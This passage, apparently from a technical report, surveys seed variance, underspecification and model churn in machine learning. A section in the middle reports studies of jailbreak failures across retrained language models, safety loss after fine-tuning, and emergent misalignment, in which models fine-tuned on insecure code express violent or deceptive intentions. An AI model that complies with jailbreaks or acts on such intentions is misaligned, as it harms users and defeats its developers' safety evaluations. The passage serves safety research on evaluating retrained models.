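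Calibration increased both calibration error and disagreement on two small datasets, of 1,000 and 1,319 records, whose scores were already well calibrated. Cavus attributes this to having only 200 to 264 held-out cases. Splitting 200 cases into ten score ranges leaves about 20 in each. If the true rate in a range is 50%, the observed rate has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, easily enough to move scores across the threshold. Each model gets its own correction, so models that had agreed may then conflict.

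Some of the improvement on the other datasets may be less useful than it looks. In several of them one outcome is rare, with up to 20 common cases for each rare one. A calibrated model of such data will seldom score anyone above 0.5, so models can agree by giving nearly everyone the same prediction. A lender would need to check how many defaulters the calibrated models still identify before counting the extra agreement as a gain.

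Calibration also matters less when decisions depend on rank. Platt scaling and beta calibration normally preserve each model's ranking, so a lender that approves the 1,000 applicants with the lowest estimated risk would approve the same people with or without calibration. Two models that rank applicants differently can still approve different people after calibration.

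## Testing for differences that held-out accuracy does not show

When a training pipeline is underspecified, retrained models with the same held-out accuracy can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs. A developer who compares only held-out accuracy cannot tell which of the models would fail there.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) simulated an epidemic with a standard model that has two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person passes on the disease and the number of days D that person stays infectious. Early in the outbreak almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, and the early case counts determine only that difference. For example, infections grow at 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 per day and D is 10 days, or if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both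 pairs of values fit the early data equally well, but the model's equations give a peak of about 30% of the population infected at once for the first pair and under 5% for the second. In the paper's simulation, the fitted values depended on where the fitting procedure started, and two models that fitted the early data identically predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

One of the models that fit equally well may be the one the developer needs, but a pipeline that checks only held-out performance selects among them arbitrarily. This set of equally good models is much the same as a Rashomon set. Research on predictive multiplicity usually counts conflicting predictions on inputs similar to the training data, whereas research on underspecification looks for differences in how the models behave on unfamiliar inputs.

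### Failing alike and failing differently

Some failures in deployment have causes other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues of a network that diagnosed skin lesions and relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors' judgement may have used information that the photograph lacks, so the most accurate model on held-out photographs has to use the ink. A model that helps to make the diagnosis would be given photographs taken before anyone had marked the lesion. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Retraining on the same data would not help, because every accurate model would learn to rely on the ink.

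In an underspecified problem, a model can fit the data equally well using the right feature or the wrong one, and chance in training affects which one it uses. Two retrained models can therefore fail on different things in deployment.

The difference affects whether a remedy lowers held-out accuracy. A model that ignores the ink would be less accurate on held-out data, because the ink predicts the label there. If the problem is only underspecified, the developer can require, for example, equal performance on images from every type of camera, and choose a model that meets this requirement from among equally accurate ones. In principle, this does not reduce accuracy.

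### The 2020 protocol

To find out whether a pipeline is underspecified, D'Amour and colleagues used a simple procedure:

1. Retrain the model several times, changing only the seed or another choice that should not matter.
2. Confirm that all the models have nearly the same held-out performance.
3. Run every model on stress tests that suit the application.
4. Compare the spread of the stress test results with the spread of the held-out results.

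"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" uses three kinds of stress test. A stratified test splits the ordinary test data into subgroups, such as patients with different skin types, and measures performance on each. A shifted test measures performance on data that differ from the training data, such as blurred images or images from a new camera. A contrastive test changes one thing about an input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't. For example, a model that scores the similarity of two sentences should give a sentence about a doctor the same score whether the other sentence is about a man or a woman.

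Models can vary by chance on a small test set, so a wide spread on a stress test does not by itself show that they differ systematically. D'Amour and colleagues also checked whether held-out performance predicted stress test performance. If it did, the models were not equivalent, and the developer could pick the one with the best held-out result. They then looked for evidence of systematic differences, in some cases with a permutation test, which shuffles the data to estimate how much spread would arise by chance.

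The protocol can detect underspecification but cannot rule it out. Changing the seed produces only some of the models a developer might reasonably have trained, and D'Amour and colleagues expected varying the architecture, the learning rate and other conventions to reveal many more.

### What the first case studies found

These are the 2020 results for systems where the protocol gave clear evidence. BERT is a language model Google released in 2018, and BiT is a large image network pretrained on a different photo collection.

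| System | Models | Held-out performance | Stress test performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (ResNet-50) | 50 | 75.9% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 points | 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Image classifier (BiT) | 30 | 86.2% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 points | 46.2% on images with altered contrast, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| Sentence similarity (BERT) | 100 | Correlation with human ratings from 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation of gender associations with job statistics from 0.3 to 0.7 |
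| Pronoun resolution (BERT) | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy | Correlation of gender associations with job statistics from 0.26 to 0.51 |

The 50 ResNet-50 networks differed only in their seed. Their accuracy was almost identical on ordinary photographs, but on pixelated ones it had a standard deviation of nearly 2.5 points. Held-out accuracy did not predict which networks would do well on the distorted images. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in unusual settings, two of the networks disagreed on 50.9% of the images, compared with 24.5% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object. They disagreed more on ObjectNet partly because the networks were right on only about a quarter of its images. But the networks' accuracies on ObjectNet also differed by more than chance would explain, which was not true on the ordinary test set. Jordan's 2023 experiment later found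 the same contrast with 1,000 networks.

For the BERT results, the researchers trained five language models from different seeds and fine-tuned each one (continued its training on a specific task) 20 times. To measure gender associations, they used each model to score how similar a sentence about, say, a doctor was to the same sentence about a man and about a woman, and compared the two scores. They did this for many occupations and correlated the results with the share of women in each job in the United States. A high correlation means the model uses gender as a shortcut. Accuracy was only weakly related to this correlation, so a model can be accurate without the shortcut.

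The pretraining seed mattered as well as the fine-tuning seed. On StereoSet, a benchmark of social stereotypes, the five BERT models' scores differed by up to 3.35 points. That was more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, which had different sizes, architectures and training data. D'Amour and colleagues concluded that a stress test result describes one trained model, and that comparing architectures or training methods requires several seeds of each.

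The medical imaging results are less conclusive. Ten models that detected eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test set. Two of them had nearly the same calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly differed on the fifth. That evidence comes from 287 images. Ten skin disease models also varied more on some skin types than overall, but the permutation test gave a p-value of 0.29 for type II and 0.03 for type IV. Across tests of four skin types, at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower would occur by chance about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues described this result as exploratory.

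They also retrained a network that predicts acute kidney injury in hospital patients, using the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The timing of a blood test is related to risk because staff order most tests in the morning, while patients who need closer monitoring may have tests at other times. But timing also depends on how a particular hospital works. The researchers trained 15 models, using five seeds for each of three kinds of recurrent network, then shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between models. Two models that differed only in the seed mostly changed their decisions for different patients or at different times.

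A version of the kidney model trained without any time-of-day information had the same held-out performance as the original. This supports the claim that developers can sometimes remove a shortcut without reducing held-out performance. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, found the same when predicting whether 85,432 people treated for prostate cancer would survive ten years. With everything else held equal, a neural network and a boosted-tree model both predicted that survival would sometimes improve as the cancer stage became more advanced, but they disagreed about where this happened. Vallon and colleagues surveyed clinicians about which features should only raise or only lower survival, and training the boosted-tree model under those constraints did not reduce its performance.

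Constraints like these fix only behaviour that somebody thought to specify. The kidney model's developers would have had to suspect the timing of blood tests before they could remove it. The stress tests have the same limitation.

### Training models to disagree

Retraining can also miss underspecification when every run finds the same shortcut. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, built a dataset that shows this. Each image is a collage of four tiles: a handwritten 0 or 1, a house number 0 or 1, a pullover or a coat, and a car or a truck. In the training images all four tiles match the label, so a model could learn the task from any one of them. In each of the four test sets, only one tile still matches the label.

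Networks trained in the ordinary way always learned the handwritten digit, which is the easiest tile. The best of eight networks with different initial weights scored 99.8% when the informative tile was the handwritten digit and about 50%, no better than guessing, when it was the house number or the vehicle. The training data don't favour the digit over the coat. The preference comes from the way neural networks learn, and retraining with new seeds cannot reveal the alternatives. Under the 2020 protocol this would still look like a structural failure, since all the networks fail in the same way.

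Teney and colleagues therefore trained several models at the same time and penalised them for using the same features. The penalty depends on each model's input gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the model's score. If we add a little random noise to an image, the change in each model's score depends, to a close approximation, only on its input gradient and the noise. The correlation between the changes in two models' scores is then cos θ, where θ is the angle between their gradients. The mutual information between the two scores, which measures how much we can learn about one from the other, is −½ ln(1 − cos²θ), which is zero when the gradients are at right angles. The penalty is therefore cos²θ, added to the training objective for every pair of models at every training image.

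With this penalty alone, the best accuracy on each test set averaged only 71.9%, even with 1,024 models. An image has so many pixels that a great many directions are at right angles to one another. Two models could therefore satisfy the penalty by reacting to different isolated pixels and still give the same answer to every realistic image. Teney and colleagues added a second penalty to prevent this. They used unlabelled images to learn a compact description of how realistic images vary, which needed about 24 dimensions for the collages. They then penalised each model in proportion to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient that corresponds to a realistic change. The full objective is the ordinary prediction error plus the two penalties, each with its own weight.

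With both penalties, eight models were enough to find all four tiles. In a final step, Teney and colleagues removed the penalties and trained each model a little longer on the parts of the image it already relied on.

| Informative tile | Ordinary training | Both penalties | Both penalties and final step | Training directly on that tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.8% | 96.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
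| House number | 50.0% | 85.1% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Vehicle | 50.0% | 62.1% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

Each figure is the accuracy of the best model on that test set. A developer without labelled data from deployment would not know which of the eight models to choose.

The same problem is clearer in Teney and colleagues' experiment on real medical data. Camelyon17 is a collection of microscope images of tissue from several hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours in images from hospitals that contributed no training data. They kept most of a pretrained network fixed and retrained only its final layer. Ordinary training gave 68.4% accuracy on the new test hospitals, with almost no variation between seeds. Their method produced some models that were worse than the ordinary one and some that were much better. After the final steps, which included combining the best models, the best result averaged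 82.5%. But accuracy on images from the training hospitals did not predict accuracy on the test hospitals, and the models that did best on one set of new hospitals were usually not the best on another. Fewer than 1,000 labelled images from the test hospitals would have been enough to choose between the models, because accuracy on a sample of that size had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the rest.

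Training models to disagree shows which rules fit the data, but not how often ordinary training would produce each one. The exact search for linear classifiers has the same limitation. Estimating those frequencies still takes repeated training.

### Language models trained from different seeds

Training a language model many times takes a lot of compute, so most evidence comes from small models. Fehlauer and colleagues used PolyPythias, a public collection with ten separately trained models of each size. They compared five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

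The models became more alike between about steps 16 and 256 of training, while they were learning how common each word is. They then diverged sharply between about steps 256 and 2,000, when they began to use context. Each model's predictions of real text improved throughout this period, and the overall loss does not show that the models were becoming less alike.

Models trained from different seeds came to agree on common words and on grammatical words such as "the" and "of", but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words they were further apart at the end of training than before it began. The larger models' late reconvergence suggests that the biggest models might agree more. But 410 million parameters is very small by current standards, and the study compared only probabilities on ordinary text and judgements of grammar.

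In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models fail to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. They used 75 models of one billion parameters each, trained on 25 data mixtures with three seeds per mixture. They gave two separate copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order, to produce 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and an automated judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not. For every pair of models, they then calculated the correlation between the two models' rates of failing to refuse each prompt, corrected for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

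| What differs between the two models | Correlation across prompts | How often the first model's weakest prompts break the second model, relative to the first | Same attack template is the most effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of examples in safety training | 0.984 | 99.4% | 67% of pairs |
| Seed of the original training | 0.811 | 93.1% | 27% of pairs |
| Seed and data of the original training | 0.779 | 91.9% | not reported |

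Two models that share their original training run fail on almost the same prompts. Two models from different runs on the same data fail on noticeably different prompts, and changing the data as well adds little to the difference. This order, from least to most different, held for all 25 data mixtures.

Much of the 0.811 correlation comes from features that every model shares. Nearly all models refuse the plainest harmful requests and fail against the strongest attacks. Chang and colleagues estimated and removed these shared effects using a subset of 1,212 prompts, each combining one of 300 requests with one of 91 attack templates. This increased the gap between the correlation for models from the same run and the correlation for models from different runs from 0.210 to 0.525.

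Data mattered more for how often a model failed overall, explaining about 49% of the variation in the models' average failure rate, compared with 32% for the original training run and 19% for the order of examples in safety training. These shares are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the data's share. But the pattern helps explain an apparent conflict in the results, since two models can have the same average failure rate and fail on different prompts.

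Keeping the same seed does little to make retrained models agree. Chang and colleagues repeated one of the original training runs twice on their own hardware, with the same data, seed and starting weights. The resulting models were barely more similar to the original, or to each other, than models trained with different seeds were. Summers and Dinneen found something similar with image networks. A developer who loses a model's weights probably can't recreate its safety behaviour by running the same code again.

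The result also held when Chang and colleagues used different safety data and when people labelled the answers instead of the automated judge, although the human check covered only four models and its interval was wide. The main uncertainty is scale. The correlation between models with different seeds was 0.784 at 150 million parameters, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at one billion, and this range of sizes is too narrow to show whether the correlation keeps rising. The models were also not trained with reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, and their safety training differed only in the order of examples.

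### Fine-tuning on harmless and harmful data

Many companies fine-tune an existing language model instead of training one from scratch. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, studied two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned each model on each of two general instruction datasets that contained no safety questions, with five seeds per combination, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. A model's harmfulness score was the share of 440 unsafe requests it fulfilled.

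All the fine-tuned models were more harmful than the models they started from, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of Llama-3.2-1B after four passes ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across the five seeds. Fraser and colleagues attribute the range to the seed. But from their account, the model's answers appear to have been generated with some randomness, so the fine-tuning seed may not explain the whole range. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that the same fixed model made different decisions on 18% to 28% of harmful prompts when only the generation settings changed.

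If each of the 440 answers had an independent 78% chance of being harmful, randomness in generation would give the score a standard deviation of about two points, and five runs would typically span less than five points. The observed range was nine points, so the fine-tuning seed probably accounts for some of it. However, the researchers chose this example because it was the most extreme, so luck probably accounts for some of the range too.

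On average, the Llama models were more harmful when their answers were generated with more randomness. But the ranges for the five seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one fine-tuned model could have found the opposite.

Fine-tuning on harmful data can also cause emergent misalignment, where a model trained only to write insecure code, for example, may start to express violent or deceptive intentions on unrelated topics. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how reliably this happens. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and on secure code for comparison, using two seeds. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table covers the five models with a statistically significant difference on at least one seed. It shows how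 much worse the insecure-code version scored than the secure-code version, with an asterisk marking each significant difference.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

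Schreiber and Goldstein count the effect as consistent only in the first two models, because the other three had a significant result on just one seed. This can mislead readers about how much the seed matters. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed the most between seeds, by 1.36 points, but it counts as consistent because both results were well above zero. Llama-3.1-70B's result of 0.99 was not significant, while Qwen3-235B's nearly identical 1.02 was. The effect sizes are more informative than the labels, since they show that a second run can double the measured misalignment.

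The second seed gave the larger effect in all five models. If the seeds were unrelated to the effect, the same seed would give the larger effect in all five models about once in 16 experiments. The result may be a coincidence, or the seed may have put the training examples in the same order for every model, but the study doesn't test this.

The proposed remedy, stopping fine-tuning early, also depended on the seed. The models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned, so Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last saved version with no significant misalignment. For DeepSeek-V3.1 this was step 8 of 40 on both seeds, but for Qwen3-235B it was step 24 on one seed and step 12 on the other. A developer who found that step 24 was safe in the first Qwen3-235B run and stopped there in the second would have released a misaligned model, so each run has to be tested to find its own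 stopping point.

### Does a safety evaluation hold for a retrained model?

A safety evaluation of one trained model may not apply to the next model from the same recipe. Whether it does depends on which stage of training the developer repeats and on what the evaluation found.

The experiments by Chang and colleagues suggest that if the developer keeps the same base model and repeats only its safety training, the new model will fail on nearly the same prompts. If the developer repeats the original training, the prompts that break the old model poorly predict which prompts will break the new one. A real successor usually has new data as well, which would add further differences.

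Reusing the old list can even create a false impression of progress. In the experiments, a model retrained on the same data failed about 7% less often than the old model on the tenth of prompts that had most often broken the old one, although nobody had made it safer. The new model has its own weak points, which the old list doesn't cover. A fair comparison requires searching for attacks on the new model with the same effort.

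An evaluation that reports an average failure rate may carry over better to a retrained model, as long as the result is further from the acceptable limit than retraining could move it. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues report, models from the same recipe were up to nine points apart. With such a recipe, a score two points below the limit would give little assurance that the next run would also stay below it.

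The hardest claim to support is that a bad behaviour will not appear. If emergent misalignment occurs in half of all training runs, neither of two runs will show it a quarter of the time. Seven of the 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested showed no significant effect on either seed, but this is only weak evidence that a third run would not show one either.

Developers would get better evidence by repeating the whole recipe from the stage they intend to rerun and giving every resulting model the same evaluation. Simple probability gives a rough idea of how many runs this takes. The second column of the table shows, with 95% confidence, how common failures could still be if every run passed. The third shows, also with 95% confidence, how many standard deviations of the scores the next run could be from the average so far, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

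| Runs | Failures could still occur in up to | Next score could differ from the average by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% of runs | 15.6 standard deviations |
| 5 | 45% of runs | 3.0 standard deviations |
| 10 | 26% of runs | 2.4 standard deviations |
| 30 | 10% of runs | 2.1 standard deviations |
| 59 | 5% of runs | 2.0 standard deviations |

Five to ten runs are therefore enough to predict a score that varies smoothly. If five runs average a 10% failure rate with a standard deviation of one point, the next run should be between about 7% and 13%. It takes many more runs to show that a serious failure is rare. Even after 59 runs without the failure, it could still occur in one run in 20.

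Training runs count as separate samples only if they repeat the stage of training that the developer plans to redo. The 100 BERT models in the 2020 study came from five original training runs, so they amount to little more than five runs for a developer who plans to train a new BERT from scratch.

Developers are unlikely to train a very large language model ten times to measure the spread between seeds. They could instead measure it on much smaller versions of the model and assume that it is similar at full size. The jailbreak study gives this assumption some support, since the gap in correlation between models from the same run and models from different runs was between 0.145 and 0.209 for all 25 data mixtures, and about the same at all three model sizes. But the largest of those models had one billion parameters, and emergent misalignment was consistent only in models with more than 200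 billion, so small versions would not show a behaviour that appears only at large scale. Evaluating a model costs much less than training one, so for now the safer course is to repeat the full evaluation on each new model before releasing it.

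## Replacing a deployed model without needless changes

A new version of a model can be more accurate on average and still be worse for some of the people who depend on it. Suppose a bank's fraud detector improves from 90% to 91% accuracy. Some customers whose payments used to go through will now have them blocked. Staff who knew where the old version went wrong have to learn the new version's mistakes. Other software may also depend on the model's scores, such as a rule that sends every payment scoring above 0.8 to an investigator, and a score of 0.8 from the new version may indicate a different risk of fraud.

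Updates that change many answers are also expensive to test. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021) explain in *Churn Reduction via Distillation* that companies often compare a candidate model with the current one in live experiments, and that people often have to judge which model was right when the two disagree.

### Corrections, negative flips and swaps

A changed answer is a correction if the update fixes an error and a negative flip if it introduces one. If there are at least three possible outputs, an update can also replace one wrong answer with another. For example, a system that sorts customers' emails by department might send a billing question to sales before the update and to repairs afterwards. The table shows two invented updates to such a system, each tested on the same 1,000 emails, of which the old model sorted 900 correctly.

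| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 895 | 850 |
| Corrections | 15 | 60 |
| Negative flips | 5 | 50 |
| Swaps between wrong answers | 5 | 20 |
| Same wrong answer as before | 80 | 20 |
| Accuracy after the update | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Churn | 2.5% | 13.0% |

The gain in accuracy is the number of corrections minus the number of negative flips, which is 10 emails for both updates. Churn is the sum of corrections, negative flips and swaps. Update B corrects four times as many errors as update A but introduces ten times as many new ones.

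With yes/no outputs, every changed answer goes either from wrong to right or from right to wrong, so the share of negative flips (right to wrong) is half the difference between churn and the gain in accuracy. On a dataset of potential Alzheimer's drugs, Prastalo and Jablonka found that two retrained models disagreed on 16.1% of molecules and differed in accuracy by 1.8 points on average. Replacing the worse model with the better one would therefore correct about 9.0% of the answers and change about 7.2% from right to wrong.

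Negative flips also make it harder to tell whether an update is an improvement. McNemar's test uses only the cases that exactly one model gets right. For update A, it compares 15 corrections with 5 negative flips, and two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. For update B, it compares 60 corrections with 50 negative flips, and the figure is about 39%. Both updates raise accuracy by the same amount, but a developer would need many more test cases to confirm the gain for update B.

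### Ways to reduce churn

Some methods keep the new model close to the old one. Others make the training procedure produce more similar models from run to run, without reference to a specific old model. The table lists the main methods and their drawbacks.

| Method | How it reduces churn | Training cost | Models run per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Pulls the new model towards the old one where the old one was right | One run per setting tried | 1 |
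| Distillation | Pulls the new model towards the old one on every example | One run per setting tried | 1 |
| Codistillation | Trains several copies to imitate each other | One run per copy, all at once | 1 |
| Label smoothing | Discourages extreme scores | About one run | 1 |
| Ensemble | Averages out differences between runs | One run per member | All members |
| Keeping both versions | Uses the old answer unless there is a reason to change it | One run, plus a rule for choosing | 2 |

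### Anchoring and distillation

Milani Fard, Cormier and colleagues proposed anchoring in their 2016 paper "Launch and Iterate". When the old model classified a training example correctly, the new model trains towards a mixture of the true label and the old model's score. When the old model was wrong, the new model trains towards the true label alone, usually with a different weight. This seems a sensible way to keep the old model's correct answers without copying its mistakes.

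Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues show that this selective use of the old model can distort the new one. Suppose 60% of applicants with a certain record repay their loans, and the old model correctly gives them all a score of 0.6. It predicts that they will all repay, so anchoring treats it as right about those who did and wrong about the others. If the mixture gives equal weight to the label and the old score, the target is 0.8 for applicants who repaid and 0 for the rest. The average target is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the new model learns to reject the whole group. Giving the examples the old model got wrong half as much weight as the others removes the distortion, but the right weight depends on how the developer mixed the targets.

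Distillation sets the new model's training target to λ times the true label plus (1 − λ) times the old model's score. It does this for every example, whether or not the old model was right. The new model trains only on the true labels when λ is 1, and only on the old scores when λ is 0. If the old model gives a group of borrowers a score of 0.6 and 60% of them repay, their average target is 0.6 for every λ, so training doesn't push the new model's score for that group away from 0.6.

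Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues prove that distillation is equivalent to training the most accurate model whose churn stays within a chosen limit. If we knew the true probability p of each output on each input, the best model within the limit would be λp + (1 − λ)g, where g is the old model's score and λ is the same for all inputs. Distillation trains on targets that mix the labels with g in the same way. With a standard loss such as squared error, the best score for a group of identical inputs is the average of their targets, and the labels average to p, so the distilled model learns the same mixture. Each churn limit therefore corresponds to some value of λ.

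In practice, the developer trains one model for each of several values of λ, measures its churn against the old model, and keeps the most accurate one within the churn limit. This is simpler than training a model under an explicit constraint. The guarantee for a real training sample assumes that any mixture of two models in the class is also in the class, which is not true of neural networks of a fixed size. The theorem also measures churn as the distance between the two models' probabilities, so a developer who cares about changed answers has to count them separately.

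Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues report that distillation performed considerably better than anchoring in experiments with several kinds of neural network. They also tried methods for making training more stable, taken from earlier work on label smoothing, codistillation and penalties on uncertain scores. These did little to keep a new model close to a particular old one, which isn't surprising, since they don't use the old model's answers.

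### Codistillation, label smoothing and ensembles

*Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* describes codistillation, in which several copies of a network train at the same time and learn from each other. Each copy first trains normally, then with an added penalty for differing from the average prediction of the other copies. The penalty starts late because early predictions are of little use and because the copies learn more from each other after they have become different. The copies can run on separate machines and imitate saved versions of each other that are tens of thousands of updates old, with little or no loss of quality.

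The developer then deploys only one copy, so predictions take no more computing power than before. The paper presents codistillation as a way to keep much of an ensemble's stability while running only one model, and reports that it made retrained models' predictions much more reproducible. Training several copies takes more computing power, but large companies may have spare machines, because adding machines to a single training run eventually stops making it faster.

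Label smoothing, which trains the network towards a score such as 0.9 instead of 1 for the correct answer, takes less compute. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) adapts the amount of smoothing to each example. Either version can be added to an existing training recipe, but neither directly makes two runs agree.

Ensembles reduce churn by averaging out the differences between runs. For the loan applicant whose score averages 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.10, two retrained models disagree 43% of the time. Averaging five independent models reduces the standard deviation to about 0.045, and two such ensembles disagree 23% of the time. Adding more models reduces the disagreement further, but every prediction requires running all of them.

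### Keeping both versions

A company can also keep the old model alongside the new one and choose between their answers for each input. It might use the new model's answer only when that model is more confident than the old one by some margin. Widening the margin reduces churn.

Suppose the old model gets 900 of 1,000 yes/no cases right and the new one 910, and they disagree on 110. The new model is right on 60 of those and the old one on 50. A rule for choosing between their answers that is right 70% of the time would get 77 of the 110 right, for an overall accuracy of 92.7%, better than either model. A rule that does no better than chance would get 55 right and lose half the gain from the update. To be worth using for accuracy alone, the rule has to be right on more than 60 of the 110, or about 55%.

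Comparing the models' confidence makes sense only if both are well calibrated, since an overconfident new model would be chosen too often. The company also has to run both models for each prediction and maintain the old one, and this becomes more expensive with each update unless it eventually retires older versions.

### The 2026 chemistry study

Prastalo and Jablonka compared several of these methods in May 2026 on predictions about molecules and materials. They started with 17 datasets and required each to have at least 60 test examples and a model at least five percentage points more accurate than always giving the most common answer. This left nine datasets. One excluded dataset appears to have met the accuracy requirement by a wide margin, and they do not explain why they left it out.

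They measured churn for each method as they had for single networks, between ten models trained on different resamples of the data. The alternatives to a single network were:

- five networks trained on the same resample from different starting weights, with their predictions averaged
- bagging, which averages networks that are each trained on a different resample
- twin networks, their own proposal, which trains two networks together on different resamples, penalises differences between their predicted probabilities, and averages their predictions
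- two cheaper ways of averaging within a single run, one using the network's weights at different stages of training and the other using dropout

The table shows churn averaged over three ways of splitting the data into training and test sets.

| Prediction task | Training examples | Single network | Five networks, same resample | Bagging, five networks | Twin networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
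| Liver injury from drugs | 304 | 16.8% | 16.5% | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Processing by a liver enzyme | 427 | 13.3% | 13.3% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Blocking a protein that pumps drugs out of cells | 780 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 6.2% | 6.8% |
| Blocking an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's | 968 | 15.6% | 15.3% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| Light emission by materials | 1,007 | 13.4% | 12.9% | 6.8% | 8.3% |
| Heat resistance of porous materials | 1,251 | 21.8% | 17.6% | 11.0% | 7.4% |
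| Entry into the brain, first dataset | 1,300 | 8.3% | 7.9% | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| Entry into the brain, second dataset | 1,305 | 8.3% | 8.1% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| Causing genetic mutations | 4,658 | 15.7% | 15.0% | 8.2% | 6.9% |

Prastalo and Jablonka report that bagging five networks reduced churn by 43% to 52% with no loss of accuracy. Averaging five networks trained on the same resample made little difference on most datasets. They conclude that most of the churn comes from the choice of training data, so averaging over starting weights can't remove it. The two methods that need less compute didn't reduce churn consistently.

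The design of the experiment gives bagging an advantage, however. One resample contains about 63% of the training examples, but five together contain more than 99%, so two bagged ensembles are trained on nearly the same data, while two single networks are trained on quite different data. With enough networks, bagging would bring churn close to zero in this experiment, even if the predictions depended heavily on which molecules were in the original dataset. A real update often adds new molecules, which resampling the old ones can't fully imitate. A fairer test would draw a new training set for each ensemble and resample within it. I expect bagging would still help, but by less than these figures suggest.

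Twin networks take about as much computing as bagging two networks, and they had lower churn on every dataset in the table. However, the strength of the penalty has to suit the problem. Prastalo and Jablonka chose the strongest penalty that lowered accuracy on the Alzheimer's dataset by no more than two points, and used the same value for the other datasets. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average, but by 7.1 points for the porous materials, so the large reduction in churn there came with a large loss of accuracy. With a penalty about twenty times weaker, accuracy on that dataset was about the same as for a single network, and churn was still 9.2 points lower.

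They also varied how much data the two networks shared. Training them on separate halves of the data reduced churn the most, by 10.1 points on average across 11 datasets, but lowered accuracy by more than five points on two of them. Training both on the same resample reduced churn by 5.3 points. The twin networks, whose resamples have about 40% of the examples in common, reduced it by 7.7 points.

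Churn can matter even when the quality of the results doesn't change. For the mutation dataset, Prastalo and Jablonka listed the ten molecules that each single network ranked as most likely to cause mutations. On average, 89% of the molecules on a list did cause mutations, but the lists from two retrained networks shared fewer than one molecule. A laboratory that chose molecules to test from such a list would test almost entirely different ones after retraining, and would probably find about as many that cause mutations. With twin networks, the lists shared six or seven molecules.

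### Finding the answers most likely to flip

A developer who can't prevent churn can try to predict where it will occur and have people check those cases. Prastalo and Jablonka ranked test molecules by how often retrained models disagreed about them. When the ranking used all ten models, reviewing the top 30% would have caught 58% to 100% of the flipped predictions, depending on the dataset. When it used only the deployed model and one extra model, the same review would have caught 48% to 83%.

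They also report that disagreement with one extra model predicts flips better than a single model's entropy. The tenth of examples ranked highest by disagreement contained 25% to 60% of the flips, compared with 21% to 47% for entropy.

The published figures for disagreement are too good to have come from one extra model. If ten models split five to five on a molecule, 25 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 56%, which is the highest possible rate. On the mutation data, the top tenth of molecules accounted for 35.5% of the flips, and overall churn was 15.2%, so average churn in the top tenth must have been about 54%. Nearly all of those molecules must have split the ten models five to five or six to four. A second model can't distinguish them so reliably from molecules on which eight of the ten agree. The ranking probably used all ten models, the same models whose flips it was meant to predict. The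 comparison therefore supports repeated retraining over entropy, but it doesn't show that one extra model is enough.

### When independently trained models must agree

Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, show that under some conditions models must give similar scores even if nobody tries to make them agree. Their "anchoring" is a step in a proof, unrelated to the 2016 training method. They consider two models trained separately on samples from the same population and measure disagreement D as the average squared difference between their scores.

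The proof starts from an identity that holds for any two models:

D = 2(E₁ + E₂ − 2Ē)

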